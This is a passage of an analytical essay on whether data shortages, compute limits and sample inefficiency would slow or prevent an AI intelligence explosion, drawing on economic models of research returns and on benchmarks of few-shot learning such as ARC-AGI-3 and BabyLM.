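Nearly all the evidence for the data argument came from measuring particular methods, such as back-propagation on ImageNet or the deep Q-network on Atari games. An intelligence explosion would involve a machine whose task is to replace such methods. To rule that out, the argument also needs Premise 4 (no better method), which the measurements don't establish. A learning curve shows how performance changes as the data grow and the method stays fixed, so it cannot show how much a better method would help.

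Yudkowsky's reply to Chollet contains some simple mathematics that makes this clearer. Laplace's rule of succession is a formula for predicting a coin that may be biased. After M heads and N tails, the probability that the next toss is heads is

(M + 1) / (M + N + 2)

The rule starts without any knowledge of the coin and learns its bias quickly. If the coin lands heads 73% of the time, the rule's estimate will be close to 73% after a couple of hundred tosses. But suppose the first twelve tosses are HTTHTTHTTHTT. The rule counts four heads and eight tails and gives the next toss a 5/14, or 36%, chance of being heads. A person who sees the same tosses notices that heads comes up every third time, and is almost sure the next toss will be heads. If the pattern continues, the rule will still give heads about a one-third chance on each toss after a million tosses, because it only counts heads and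 tails and ignores their order.

So the number of examples a task requires depends on the learner as well as the task. In this case, changing the learner achieves what no amount of extra data could. The example doesn't show that such a change exists for every skill, or that a machine would find it.

Human researchers had been finding smaller improvements, such as those behind the improved Atari programs. A machine as good at research as those people could presumably find more, and find them faster if it ran faster. Yudkowsky imagines AI researchers whose brains run a thousand times faster, who have computers but may not do new experiments in physics or biology. He guesses that progress would speed up by a factor of 50, not 1,000, because they would still have to wait for their computers to finish tests. He also guesses that making only the computers a thousand times faster would speed up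 progress by a factor of 5 at most. No data support these numbers. But even with the waiting, a factor of 50 would fit a year of progress into about a week.

The computer scientist Boaz Barak agreed with parts of Chollet's essay but not with its title. He thought that simulating a larger and faster population of average people would be enough to speed up discovery, though he considered it more likely that people would keep accelerating science as they always had, by using each generation of tools to build the next. Neither route requires a machine that can learn from few examples.

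### A ceiling says little about the floor above

Benthall's paper looks like an exception, because it tries to prove that self-improvement is difficult. Benthall posted it in 2017 on LessWrong, an online forum where people had discussed the intelligence explosion for years, and asked for criticism. A commenter credits the main objections to the users jimrandomh and dogiv.

One of these objections is that the paper mistakes a limit on self-improvement for a reason to expect none. No system can do better than a perfect Bayesian update, so resistance to improving accuracy becomes infinite at that point. But the dispute with Bostrom is about what happens just above human level, and the limit may be far above that.

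Bostrom's growth equation, on which Benthall builds, can show how little a distant limit matters. Growth in intelligence is effort divided by resistance. Let effort equal intelligence I, with human level at 1, and let resistance be

R = 1 / (1 − I/K)

where K is the highest intelligence possible. As I gets close to K, resistance becomes infinite, as Benthall requires. If K is 1,000, resistance takes these values:

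| Intelligence | Resistance |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.001 |
| 10 | 1.01 |
| 100 | 1.11 |
| 500 | 2 |
| 900 | 10 |
| 1,000 | Infinite |

A system that starts at human level reaches 100 times human level only about 2% later than it would with no ceiling. If K is instead 2, the system never reaches twice human level. The outcome depends on K, but the paper contains no estimate of it. Its entries of "infinite" for accuracy and speed are therefore compatible with either an explosion or almost no improvement.

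The commenter's other main objection is to Benthall's claim that a system cannot intelligently improve its prior, or starting beliefs. The commenter replies that people learn their priors, from earlier experience or by thinking, and that this is a large part of becoming clever. If reasoning were only Bayes' theorem applied over and over, people would differ only in how fast they thought and how much they had seen. The person who spotted the pattern in the coin tosses made better use of the same data than someone applying Laplace's rule would. The commenter adds that to prevent an explosion, resistance would have to rise at least in proportion to intelligence in the range that matters, and that Benthall gives little support for this.

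The remaining entry is data, which Benthall left open. A system does have to interact with the world to collect data, but this rules out rapid self-improvement only for a machine cut off from the world. The same commenter expects that an AI with internet access would have a "data overhang", meaning far more material than it could process in any reasonable time. Such a system would have to search harder for new data only after it had used up what was already there. How long that would take is an empirical question that Benthall's mathematics does not address.

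Some of the critics also conceded points. The commenter who raised the data overhang thought that strictly limiting an AI's access to data probably would slow an intelligence explosion. Another agreed with Benthall that resistance must rise as a system improves. That commenter wrote that exponential growth in the real world always levels off, both for mould in a fridge and for a nuclear explosion, and that the difference between them is scale.

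The paper therefore supports only its conditional conclusion about the rising cost of data and hardware, and does not come close to ruling out an intelligence explosion. On the forum, Benthall described the aim more modestly, as shifting attention from the theory of AI to how society organises the collection and storage of data. That advice could be good even if an explosion is possible.

### What the critics could still reply

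The critics' best answer is that none of these objections came with a better learning method. Cegłowski gave a version of this answer at the end of his talk, when he compared the study of the mind in 2016 to alchemy in the seventeenth century. The alchemists were careful experimenters, and they were right that matter consists of tiny parts and that other metals can be turned into gold. But their instruments were not precise enough to show that the products of a reaction weigh as much as the ingredients, and modern chemistry did not begin until the eighteenth century. Although the alchemists were right about what was possible, they did not know how to do it or how long it would take.

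The human brain was similarly limited as evidence. It showed that a system could learn a new game in minutes, but nobody knew how to build one that did. Lake and colleagues had made progress with handwritten characters, but said that even there the full human ability was still out of reach. MIRI's first response to Cegłowski's claim that AI improves by adding data was "That may be true". It then said that superintelligence is worth preparing for even if it is far away, and added in brackets that the claim might also be false. It offered no example of a machine that had found a better way to learn.

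A critic could also object that these replies assume a machine that can do AI research. If the methods of 2016 needed too much data to produce one, it hardly mattered how quickly such a machine could improve itself. This is a serious reason to expect a long wait for the first one, but not to expect slow progress afterwards, because it would have arrived only once somebody had solved the problem of sample inefficiency or found enough data to get around it.

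It was therefore reasonable in 2016 to doubt that rapid self-improvement was close. Cegłowski's observations about data were good evidence for that doubt, as long as the methods stayed roughly the same. Nobody on either side could estimate how long the methods would stay that way.

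## The case that data slows self-improvement without stopping it

Ten years after Cegłowski's talk, AI systems were doing much of the research at the companies that build them, and several writers had begun to estimate how long a need for data would delay self-improvement. The research organisation Forethought takes a middle position in its report of 8 September 2026 on data bottlenecks. It looked hard for a shortage of data that would keep self-improvement from accelerating, but found only some that would slow it down.

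### Three kinds of shortage

Forethought distinguishes between the quantity, quality and coverage of data. A developer who lacks quantity has too few examples of a familiar kind, such as encyclopedia articles or programming exercises of a given difficulty. A developer who lacks quality has examples of the right skill but needs better ones, such as an expert's worked solution to a hard mathematics problem. A developer who lacks coverage has no examples of the skill at all. For instance, the training data may include many finished financial spreadsheets but none of the steps analysts took to build them.

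These shortages could arise in any of three phases, which Forethought expects to overlap somewhat.

| Phase | Main shortages | Forethought's expectation |
|---|---|---|
| AI comes to match people at AI research | Quantity and quality of text for pretraining, coverage of research work | Possibly a significant delay |
| A software intelligence explosion inside data centres | Quality above human level, coverage of newly invented techniques | Slower progress that still accelerates |
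| Wide deployment across the economy | Coverage of most jobs | Most work in competitive industries automated within about a year |

The quantity of data no longer has to grow in the second phase, because progress in software largely consists of getting the same ability from less computation and less data. Researchers can also reuse the same data across experiments. But Forethought thinks better data may account for a large part of what researchers have measured as better software, and Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests it might account for most of it. A fixed quantity of data may therefore be enough only if its quality keeps rising.

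### Before AI can do the research

Forethought concedes the most about the first phase. Limits on the quantity and quality of text already reduce what developers gain from larger pretraining runs, and the lack of data on some skills may be a bigger obstacle. Models can read an enormous amount of code, but much less material that shows research taste, the judgement of what is worth trying. Skills that models learn through reinforcement learning also seem to transfer only partly to other tasks. If that doesn't change, companies may have to record researchers at their screens, or build separate practice tasks for most parts of AI research. Forethought did not focus on this phase and doesn't estimate the delay.

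Such tasks are slow to build. Peter McIntyre's company, Trajectory Labs, makes practice tasks for several leading AI companies. In Transformer's July 2026 article *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, he describes some that train models to resist prompt injection attacks. Designing them takes expert attackers, and only a limited number are available to hire. Tom Reed, a former researcher at the policy group GovAI, told the same publication that many small frictions could lengthen the process by several years. Reed imagines every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wearing a camera and narrating their work. A developer would first need months of recordings, and the first attempt to use them wouldn't work.

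TSMC is a poor example for a software intelligence explosion, which does not depend on better chips. The experts in writing code and running experiments already work at the AI companies. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) add in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that these companies have unmatched data on their own work, and that much of this work is digital and has clear measures of success. Reed's doubt is harder to answer for the parts of research that give slow or unclear feedback, such as choosing a direction for the next two years. The need for data could plausibly delay the start of an explosion for a long time.

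### Better examples than any expert can give

The first of Forethought's two brakes on the explosion itself concerns the quality of data. Developers now pay specialists for training examples. OpenAI, for example, reportedly paid more than 100 former investment bankers about $150 an hour to build financial models for its systems to learn from. Other firms turn complicated human-written software into exercises in which an AI has to reproduce it. In both cases people already had the skill, and the developer only had to put it into a form that an AI could learn from. Forethought calls the best data that developers can easily get this way the "human-quality ceiling".

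Above that ceiling, an AI would have nobody left to copy, so it would have to make examples better than any it had seen. It could, for instance, think about one problem for a very long time and then train a successor to reach the same answer quickly, or practise writing better software than anyone has written. Forethought expects this to be possible because setting a hard problem and checking the answer is easier than solving it, and experts already write exercises that they couldn't solve themselves. But even if models learn well from what other models write, producing such examples takes far more thought than copying an expert, so progress would slow down when AI passed the ceiling.

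The slowdown may be small. In many areas, developers have been approaching the limit of what human examples can teach for some time. If software progress in those areas has not slowed, which Forethought considers plausible, human examples were less important than they seemed.

### New techniques without textbooks

Forethought calls its other brake the "paradigm tax". The argument starts from the point at which a company's AIs alone would make about as much research progress as its human researchers alone. The AIs would reach this point by being fast, numerous and very well read, while still being poor at learning from few examples.

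Being well read helps only with techniques that people have written about. Today's models learned how language models work from millions of blog posts, tutorials, answers to questions and pieces of code, which show the same ideas in many different settings, rather than from the few papers that introduced the main ideas. If an AI invents a better kind of network, none of this material exists for it. Discovering a technique is also easier than understanding it deeply, and Forethought points out that people understand general relativity far better now than Einstein did in 1917. An AI that equals human researchers on existing techniques could therefore fall behind them on the ones it invents.

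It could write the missing tutorials itself, but it would have to produce a large and varied collection. Companies could also improve the way models learn so that they need fewer examples. Both approaches take time. A company could avoid the delay by sticking to old techniques, but then it would miss the improvements from new ones.

The paradigm tax is a mild form of Premise 3 (fresh start). A new technique makes part of the system's knowledge obsolete, but it keeps its mathematics, English and most of its programming skills. Over time, the AI may even gain the advantage over human researchers, because no person can have ten years' experience of a technique invented last month, while thousands of copies of an AI could practise it in parallel.

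A commenter on Forethought's report raised a more serious difficulty. Research taste has to keep up with a changing field, and a system that needs masses of examples to acquire taste would always be behind. The commenter thought there was a good chance that no meaningful explosion could start until AI learned about as efficiently as people do. Forethought suggests in a footnote that people would keep doing the parts of research for which there is little data. That would help at first, but those parts would move at human speed.

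### Flat taxes and growing taxes

Forethought's central claim is that both brakes slow every step by about the same proportion, so progress still accelerates. Suppose AI would otherwise take four months to get from human level to somewhat above it, and one more month to reach superintelligence. If both steps take 50% longer, they take six months and a month and a half, so the second is still four times as fast as the first.

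Over a longer series of steps, the effect of the tax depends on whether it compounds. Suppose that, without the tax, the first step takes 12 months and each later step takes 0.7 times as long as the one before. As steps are added, the total time approaches 12 / (1 − 0.7), or 40 months. The table compares this with a tax that stays at 50% and with one that starts at 50% and compounds, multiplying the step time by a further 1.5 at every step.

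| Step | No tax | Flat 50% tax | Compounding 50% tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 months | 18 months | 18 months |
| 2 | 8.4 | 12.6 | 18.9 |
| 3 | 5.9 | 8.8 | 19.8 |
| 4 | 4.1 | 6.2 | 20.8 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 27.9 |
| All steps | 40 | 60 | No limit |

The flat tax adds 20 months in total. The compounding tax grows by 50% per step, which raises the ratio between steps from 0.7 to 0.7 × 1.5, or 1.05, so each step takes longer than the last and progress decelerates. If the tax grew by only 20% per step, the ratio would be 0.84 and progress would still accelerate. In this example, progress accelerates as long as the tax grows by less than about 43% per step.

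Forethought therefore has to explain why the tax would stay roughly constant. It argues that once AI has passed the human-quality ceiling, no later step can draw on human examples, so every step loses the same help. Similarly, new techniques always arrive without a library of human writing about them. Forethought also describes two ways the tax could shrink. Once models learn well from a few write-ups, the paradigm tax disappears. And if data gets gradually harder to improve as it approaches the ceiling, past progress already includes that difficulty, and progress beyond the ceiling would be faster than the past trend suggests.

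This argument establishes that the loss of human help is the same at every step, but replacing that help could still take more effort each time, because checking may get harder as the work gets more advanced. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026), a survey of research on self-improvement, lists the increasing demands of validation among the things that may limit long-term growth. If a system has to run a week-long experiment to find out whether an example is any good, and its successor has to run a month-long one, the effort is growing. It stays constant only if AI gets better at making and checking examples as fast as the job gets harder. This is most likely where a computer can easily check the result, as it can when the aim is to make a program run faster.

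Some delays would be fixed rather than proportional. Suppose each step in the example also includes a three-month wait that no AI can shorten. The steps then take 15 months, 11.4, 8.9 and so on, approaching a minimum of three months. If each step is worth a year of progress at the old human pace, progress under AI levels off at four times that pace. Chan and colleagues note that the longest training runs can currently take three months or more, though developers can also keep improving a model after pretraining without starting a new run.

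Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, defines generation time as the time from one AI to its improved successor, and considers it highly unlikely that this time can shrink indefinitely. One likely course, in Ord's view, is that progress accelerates while generations get shorter, then becomes steady but very fast exponential growth, and finally plateaus. Limited training data is one possible cause of the plateau. However, progress can still accelerate when generation time is fixed. If one three-month generation doubles capability and the next quadruples it, the doubling time falls from three months to six weeks.

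Forethought would be surprised if data made the explosion take more than twice as long. In the example, twice as long would be 80 months instead of 40. No measurement supports Forethought's guess, and it leaves out any delay in the first phase.

### The returns to research

Whether the steps get shorter at all, even without a data tax, depends on a number that economists of AI call r, the returns to research effort. Chan and colleagues define it through a model of how fast software improves:

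dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

A is the quality of AI software and E is the amount of research labour. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much extra labour helps, and β (beta) measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Once AI does all the research, better software provides proportionally more labour, either because the same computers can run more AI researchers or because each one is more capable. E is then proportional to A, and the growth rate of A is

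c × A^(λ−β)

where c is a constant. If λ is larger than β, growth speeds up as software improves. The returns parameter is r = λ/β. When r is above 1, progress accelerates. At exactly 1 it keeps a constant pace, and below 1 it gradually fades. In plainer terms, r is roughly the number of times software doubles in quality when the total research effort so far doubles. If r is 1.4, twice the effort produces software about 2.6 times as good, which more than pays for the next doubling of effort.

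This makes Forethought's claim more precise. A flat data tax lowers c but doesn't change r. A growing tax has the same effect as a larger β, so it lowers r and can push it below 1.

Chan and colleagues take their values from *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025), which gives central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. With the average values of 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β, each doubling of software quality takes about 76% as long as the last. If the first takes four and a half months, progress becomes ten times as fast within about a year and a half. A data tax would have to grow by more than about 31% per doubling to stop this acceleration. If it grew by 50% per doubling, r would fall from about 1.39 to 0.88.

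These figures are very uncertain. For two of the three areas, the plausible range for r extends below 1. A λ of 1.40 is also suspiciously high, because it implies that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles progress. Economists usually assume λ is at most 1, since researchers get in each other's way and duplicate work. With λ at 1 and the same r, each doubling would take about 82% as long as the last, and the tenfold speed-up would take almost two years.

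The estimates also come from years when people were improving the data. If much of the measured progress came from filtering internet data and hiring experts, and those gains run out, r may be lower than estimated. Forethought admits that forecasts, including its own, would then have been too aggressive. Ho and Whitfill propose experiments to isolate the role of data, which would help far more than another estimate from the same years.

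Other recent models are no more conclusive. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, points out that in the usual equation, enough mediocre researchers can replace one brilliant one. Tadepalli's alternative has two requirements for an explosion: AI must take over new research tasks fast enough, and it must get cheaper to run on the tasks it can already do. The returns on both must exceed 1, and they are about 3.45 for new tasks but only 1.07 for efficiency. When Tadepalli varied the inputs across their plausible ranges, an explosion occurred in 49% of 200,000 simulations. That share depends heavily on which ranges one considers plausible, so it should not be read as the probability of an explosion.

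In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) calculate that each extra point on an index of AI capability would have to raise research effort by at least 15% for progress to accelerate without more computing power or people. Their rough estimate for recent models is 9%, based on a company's survey of its own engineers, whose results are probably overstated. They expect the figure to rise.

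### Scarce computing power

A shortage of computing power could keep r below 1 even if a shortage of data did not. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) calls this one of the strongest objections to a software intelligence explosion.

Some software improvements work well only in very large training runs. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example in which capability equals

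min(A, T) × T

where A is the quality of the algorithms, T is the computing power used for training, and min means the smaller of the two. If T is 10, improving A from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100. Improving A further, to 1,000, achieves nothing until someone builds more computers. Real algorithms are less extreme, but Forethought considers it possible that progress would be half as fast if training computation stayed constant. That would halve r. Applied to Ho and Whitfill's central estimates, this gives a range from 0.6 to 0.95, which is too low for acceleration.

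AI researchers need computers for their experiments, however many researchers there are. Ho and Whitfill calculate that if about two-thirds of the returns to research come from computing power, adding researchers alone brings only about a third of the usual benefit, and r falls below 1. According to Chan and colleagues, the limited evidence suggests that a software intelligence explosion can't happen if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. Nobody knows whether they have to, but researchers can already predict some large-scale results from very small experiments, and AI might get better at this.

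Forethought treats the shortage of computing power as a separate problem from data, but the two are connected. An AI that has run out of human examples can make better ones by thinking for longer, and this uses the same scarce computers as the experiments. The more computation each new example takes, the less remains for research. Part of the data shortage therefore becomes a shortage of computing power, and the slowdown from limited data, which looks constant when computers are plentiful, might grow when they are scarce.

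### Learning everyone else's job

An AI that had become superhuman at AI research would still lack data on most other jobs. Forethought expects that by then it would learn at least as efficiently as people, so it would need about as much experience as a human trainee. If 1,000 people in each job recorded their screens and wore cameras for four months, the AI would have more than 300 years of experience of that job. Forethought is less sure that companies would share such data, since it may be what gives them an advantage over competitors. Companies might agree if the AI trained on their data worked only for them.

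Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, doubts that efficient learning would help this much. For most jobs there is plenty of writing about the work but almost no record of anyone doing it, and a learner that needs a thousandth as many examples still cannot learn the job if there are none. AI researchers in a data centre could not easily invent the missing data, because they would have no reliable way to tell whether their simulations were right. Reed notes that even in programming, human maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on one well-known test. Reed concludes that AI will have to learn most skills by working in the real economy, where customers and competitors react in ways that nobody can know in advance.

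Forethought's cameras would partly answer this objection by recording people doing the work. Reed's argument is stronger for work people have never done. For example, recordings of salespeople don't show what customers will pay for a product nobody has sold. Cunningham and colleagues allow for an acceleration confined to AI research and similar work that computers can check, while progress elsewhere continues at its usual pace. In that case, Premise 2 (outside supply) would fail for the research that produces better AI but still hold for much of what people want AI to do.

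## Do machines still need vast numbers of examples for each new task?

In 2016 the evidence for Premise 1, that machines need far more examples than people, came from programs that began each task with random weights, such as the one that played 924 hours of *Frostbite*. A modern language model has already trained on trillions of words when a user gives it a new task, and it may then need four examples or none. The premise looks true if we count those trillions of words but false if we count only the four examples, so we should consider how much data a new task requires separately from how much the model's whole training requires.

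### How raw text replaced labels

Pretraining turns every position in a text into an exercise, with the next token as the answer. The model gives each possible token a probability, and training adjusts the weights to reduce

loss = −log P(next token | all earlier tokens)

With natural logarithms, the loss is 0.69 if the model gave the correct token a probability of 50%, and 4.6 if the probability was 1%.

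Many of these exercises are tasks for which developers used to buy labels. Predicting the last word of "The French word for cheese is fromage" means translating "cheese". Predicting how many stars follow a film review means judging whether the reviewer liked the film. Nobody labels these passages by task, but a model that can translate and judge reviews will predict them better than one that can't.

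This removed the need for labels but did not reduce the number of examples. The technical report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a pretraining dataset of more than 32 trillion tokens, about 25 million for every labelled photograph in ImageNet.

### Four examples of an invented rule

In-context learning means picking up a task from examples or instructions in the prompt, with no change to the model's weights. Suppose a user types this:

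```
coin → dax
sofa → wug
ticket → dax
horse → wug
button →
```

A capable model continues with "dax". Because the words are made up, the model can't have learned from its training text that a dax is something small enough to fit in a pocket. It inferred this from four examples, about as many as a person would need.

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) gives one explanation of how language models learn from examples in a prompt. It studies attention heads, the parts of a model that carry information forward from earlier tokens. Some pairs of heads form a circuit that copies earlier text. The first head tags each token with the token that came before it. When a token such as "coin" appears again, the second head, called an induction head, uses these tags to find the token that followed "coin" earlier and makes that token more likely to come next.

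Exact copying would be enough if the last line of the prompt were "coin" again. For "button", the circuit has to match earlier words that are similar in the right way. Olsson and colleagues found heads in larger models that seem to do this. In small models, switching off the induction heads removed most of the ability to learn from context. In large models, the evidence linking the heads to this ability was mainly that both appeared at the same point in training.

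Another explanation concerns what the model computes. Xie, Raghunathan and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, argue that predicting text requires working out what kind of document it is, and that a prompt full of examples sets the same problem. In simplified form:

P(answer | prompt) = sum over tasks of P(answer | task, prompt) × P(task | prompt)

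Suppose the model starts with only two possible rules, that a dax is small or that a dax is made of metal, and gives them equal probability. The coin and sofa examples fit both rules, so after two lines the chance that a plastic button is a dax is still 50%. The ticket example fits only the first rule, so the chance rises to 100%. That one example is enough to identify the rule because the model already has the ideas of smallness and metal and only has to choose between them.

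Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) provided evidence for this view in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*. They replaced the correct labels in prompts with random ones, and the models did almost as well as before on a range of ordinary classification tasks. The examples apparently showed the models which task to do and what an answer looks like, rather than teaching them the task. But examples must sometimes do more than that, since random labels would make the dax prompt unsolvable. Jerry Wei and colleagues (2023) also found, in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, that large models could follow deliberately swapped labels, while small ones mostly kept to the usual meanings. The two explanations are compatible, because a copying circuit could be part of how a model carries out the inference.

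### From trivia to Kalamang

OpenAI's GPT-3 made in-context learning famous in 2020. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* reports its scores with no examples, with one, and with as many as would fit in the prompt, typically 10 to 100. On TriviaQA, a collection of general-knowledge questions, GPT-3 got 64.3% right with no examples, 68.0% with one and 71.2% with many. The last score matched or beat the best systems that were fine-tuned for the test and, like GPT-3, had to answer from memory. GPT-3 reached nine-tenths of that score without any examples. Because example questions don't supply the answers to other trivia questions, the remaining gain came largely from showing GPT-3 how to use what it had already learned.

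A fairer test of learning needs a subject that is almost absent from the training text. *A Benchmark for Learning to Translate a New Language from One Grammar Book* (Tanzer, Suzgun and colleagues, 2023) tested models on Kalamang, a language of western New Guinea with fewer than 200 speakers. The models received passages from a linguist's grammar, a word list and some translated sentences, and the best of them came close to a person who had studied the same materials. On a 0 to 100 scale of overlap with a correct translation, the best models scored 44.7 into English and 45.8 into Kalamang, while the person scored 51.6 and 57.0.

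In *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language from One Grammar Book?*, Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024) tested a grammar book's explanations separately from its translated example sentences, and found that nearly all of the benefit came from the translated sentences. An ordinary translation model fine-tuned on those sentences did about as well as a large model given the book. Marcus had complained in 2018 that deep learning could not learn from a definition. A modern model can easily learn his example, the invented word "schmister", from its definition, but the models of 2024 still could not make much use of several hundred pages of grammatical explanations at once, and relied on the examples instead. The book contained only a modest number of examples, though, whereas a translation system of 2016 would have needed millions.

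### A thousand examples, or one

Fine-tuning does change the weights, and in early 2025 several groups found that it could work with surprisingly little data. *LIMO* (Ye, Huang and colleagues, 2025) and *s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned the same model on mathematical problems with long worked solutions. *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) went further, using only one training example. AIME 2024 is a set of 30 difficult problems for American school students, and MATH-500 has 500 competition problems.

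| Work | Starting model | Examples | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIMO | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 817 | AIME 2024 | 16.5% | 57.1% |
| LIMO | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 817 | MATH-500 | 79.4% | 94.8% |
| s1 | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 1,000 | AIME 2024 | 26.7% | 56.7% |
| s1 | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 1,000 | MATH-500 | 84.0% | 93.0% |
| Wang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 1 | MATH-500 | 36.0% | 73.6% |

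The AIME figures are rough. The two groups' scores for the same starting model differ by about three problems out of 30. The s1 result also includes a trick that makes the model think for longer before it answers, and the model scored 50.0% without it. Still, both gains are far too large to be noise.

Wang and colleagues trained a model on a single example, but the model attempted that problem many times, using reinforcement learning with an automatic check of the answer. Its score on MATH-500 rose by 37.6 percentage points, and all but 8.6 of those points came from writing answers in a form that the grading program accepted.

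The obvious objection is that a model can't learn competition mathematics from 817 problems, let alone one, and that the training only drew out skills from pretraining. Ye and colleagues largely agree, proposing that a few good demonstrations are enough when a model has already absorbed the relevant knowledge. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) offers the best evidence for the objection. Rewarding a Qwen mathematics model at random raised its MATH-500 score by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for rewarding correct answers. Random rewards carry no information about mathematics, so the model must already have had the ability. Models from other families gained little or nothing from random rewards.

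People also draw on earlier learning when they take up a new task, so relying on pretraining doesn't set machines apart. Still, small training sets work only where pretraining has already supplied the knowledge the task needs. A thousand examples can teach a model to reason at greater length with algebra it already knows, but they can't supply the vocabulary of Kalamang, a language barely present in its pretraining data.

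### Learning an unfamiliar game

ARC-AGI is a series of tests, begun by François Chollet, that tries to measure learning instead of knowledge. The third version, which appeared in March 2026, consists of small turn-based games without instructions. The player has to find out what the controls do, what the goal is and how to reach it. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) sets out a scoring rule that counts actions, including those spent exploring:

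level score = (human actions / AI actions)²

The score for a level can't exceed 115%. If people typically finish a level in 20 actions, an AI that takes 40 gets 25% and one that takes 200 gets 1%. The score comes close to testing Premise 1 directly, since each action is one piece of experience with a new task.

People can solve every game. The early results strongly favoured them over machines, but within months that had changed. The table combines the scores from ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* and *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* with the December results from Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026).

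| Model | When in 2026 | Standard setup | Developer's own memory features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | Before September | 0.18% | – |
| GPT-5.5 | Before September | 0.43% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | December | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | December | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | December | 81.2% | – |

In the standard setup, a model keeps only the notes it writes. The other setup also preserves its hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long histories. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already shown that these changes tripled the score of the older GPT-5.6. Limited memory therefore caused some of the earlier failures.

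With those features, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and on average about half as many. The comparison group was roughly 500 members of the public with no special skill at puzzles. ARC Prize had expected AI to need many more actions than people even when it won, and says that this now holds only for brute-force approaches. A decade earlier, AI had needed several hundred times as much play as people to learn *Frostbite*.

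This doesn't require a giant company's model either. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system, built on an open model, that scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard in nine hours on a single graphics card. The system tests guesses about a game in short bursts of moves and saves confirmed rules, rejected guesses and useful code to files. It does no training on the test games, so all the learning is in the prompt and the files.

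AI takes few actions but uses a lot of computation. The GPT-6 Astra runs cost between about $17,000 and $50,000 each, while the human players received roughly $13 per game attempted, plus $5 for each one they finished. The games also have fixed rules, no chance events, and an end to every level, so a perfect score can't show how well the ability would carry over to open-ended tasks in the real world. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, calls the result impressive but says that nobody knows how robust the ability is, and he expects plenty of trouble with such tasks.

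### Remembering it next week

A person who learns a game on Monday can still play it on Friday, but a language model's weights normally stay fixed after release, so it loses whatever it works out in a conversation unless something saves it. Frieder's files are one solution. They work well for rules that fit on a few pages, but less well for a skill like speaking Kalamang, where the model would have to reread the book each time.

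The alternative is to put the new knowledge into the weights, and here machines still learn badly from few examples. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models on invented facts of the form "A is B", such as a composer's name followed by the title of a work. When asked for A given B, the models were no more likely to give the right name than a random one. A model can easily answer in both directions if the same sentence is in its prompt.

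*Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) measured something similar with short passages of text. A model answered 32.7% of questions about a passage correctly without seeing it, and 33.5% after fine-tuning on it. When the model learned to write out useful implications of the passage and trained on those as well, it reached 47.0%. It needed many rewritten copies to do this, whereas a person might remember half of a page after reading it once. The model also got worse at earlier passages as it took in new ones, which is called catastrophic forgetting.

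These experiments used older and smaller models, but in September 2026 Forethought still listed learning from little data, and applying that learning in new situations, among the things AI does worse than people.

Premise 1 is therefore no longer true in general for learning one additional task. It is false when the task builds on what pretraining covered and everything new fits in the prompt, as in a large share of programming and mathematics. It is still true when the model has to retain new knowledge without notes, and probably when the work is messy and little of it has been written down.

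### The bill for the whole education

According to studies cited in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026), children reach adult-like grammar by about age five, after hearing roughly 50 million words. Researchers often use 100 million words as a generous estimate of human exposure. The table compares that figure with the training data of recent models, counting a token as three-quarters of a word. *Memory vs. Context* (2026) gives the totals for Qwen3 and Ministral-3. *Motif 3* (2026) gives its own total, which I have converted to the more usual way of counting tokens.

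| Learner | Training text | Multiple of 100 million words |
|---|---|---|
| Child of five | About 50 million words | 0.5 |
| Ministral-3 | 1 to 3 trillion tokens | 7,500 to 22,500 |
| Motif 3 | More than 15 trillion tokens | More than 110,000 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | More than 32 trillion tokens | More than 240,000 |
| Qwen3 | 36 trillion tokens | 270,000 |

Someone who read 250 words a minute for sixteen hours a day would need about 270,000 years to get through DeepSeek-V4's collection.

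The ratio exaggerates the difference in learning ability, because the models learn far more than a child does. They pick up law, chemistry, dozens of languages and most programming languages, and developers keep adding text for as long as it helps. A child also learns from more than words. The computer scientist Yann LeCun has argued that a four-year-old's eyes have taken in about as much raw data as the largest language models are trained on. This is a fair point about understanding the physical world, but it explains less about language, which blind children also learn well.

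### Models on a child's allowance

A better comparison holds the data fixed. The BabyLM Challenge, which began in 2023, asks researchers to train language models on at most 100 million words, or at most 10 million, roughly what a child hears in a year. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (Warstadt, Wilcox and colleagues, 2025) puts the usual gap in data between models and children at three or four orders of magnitude.

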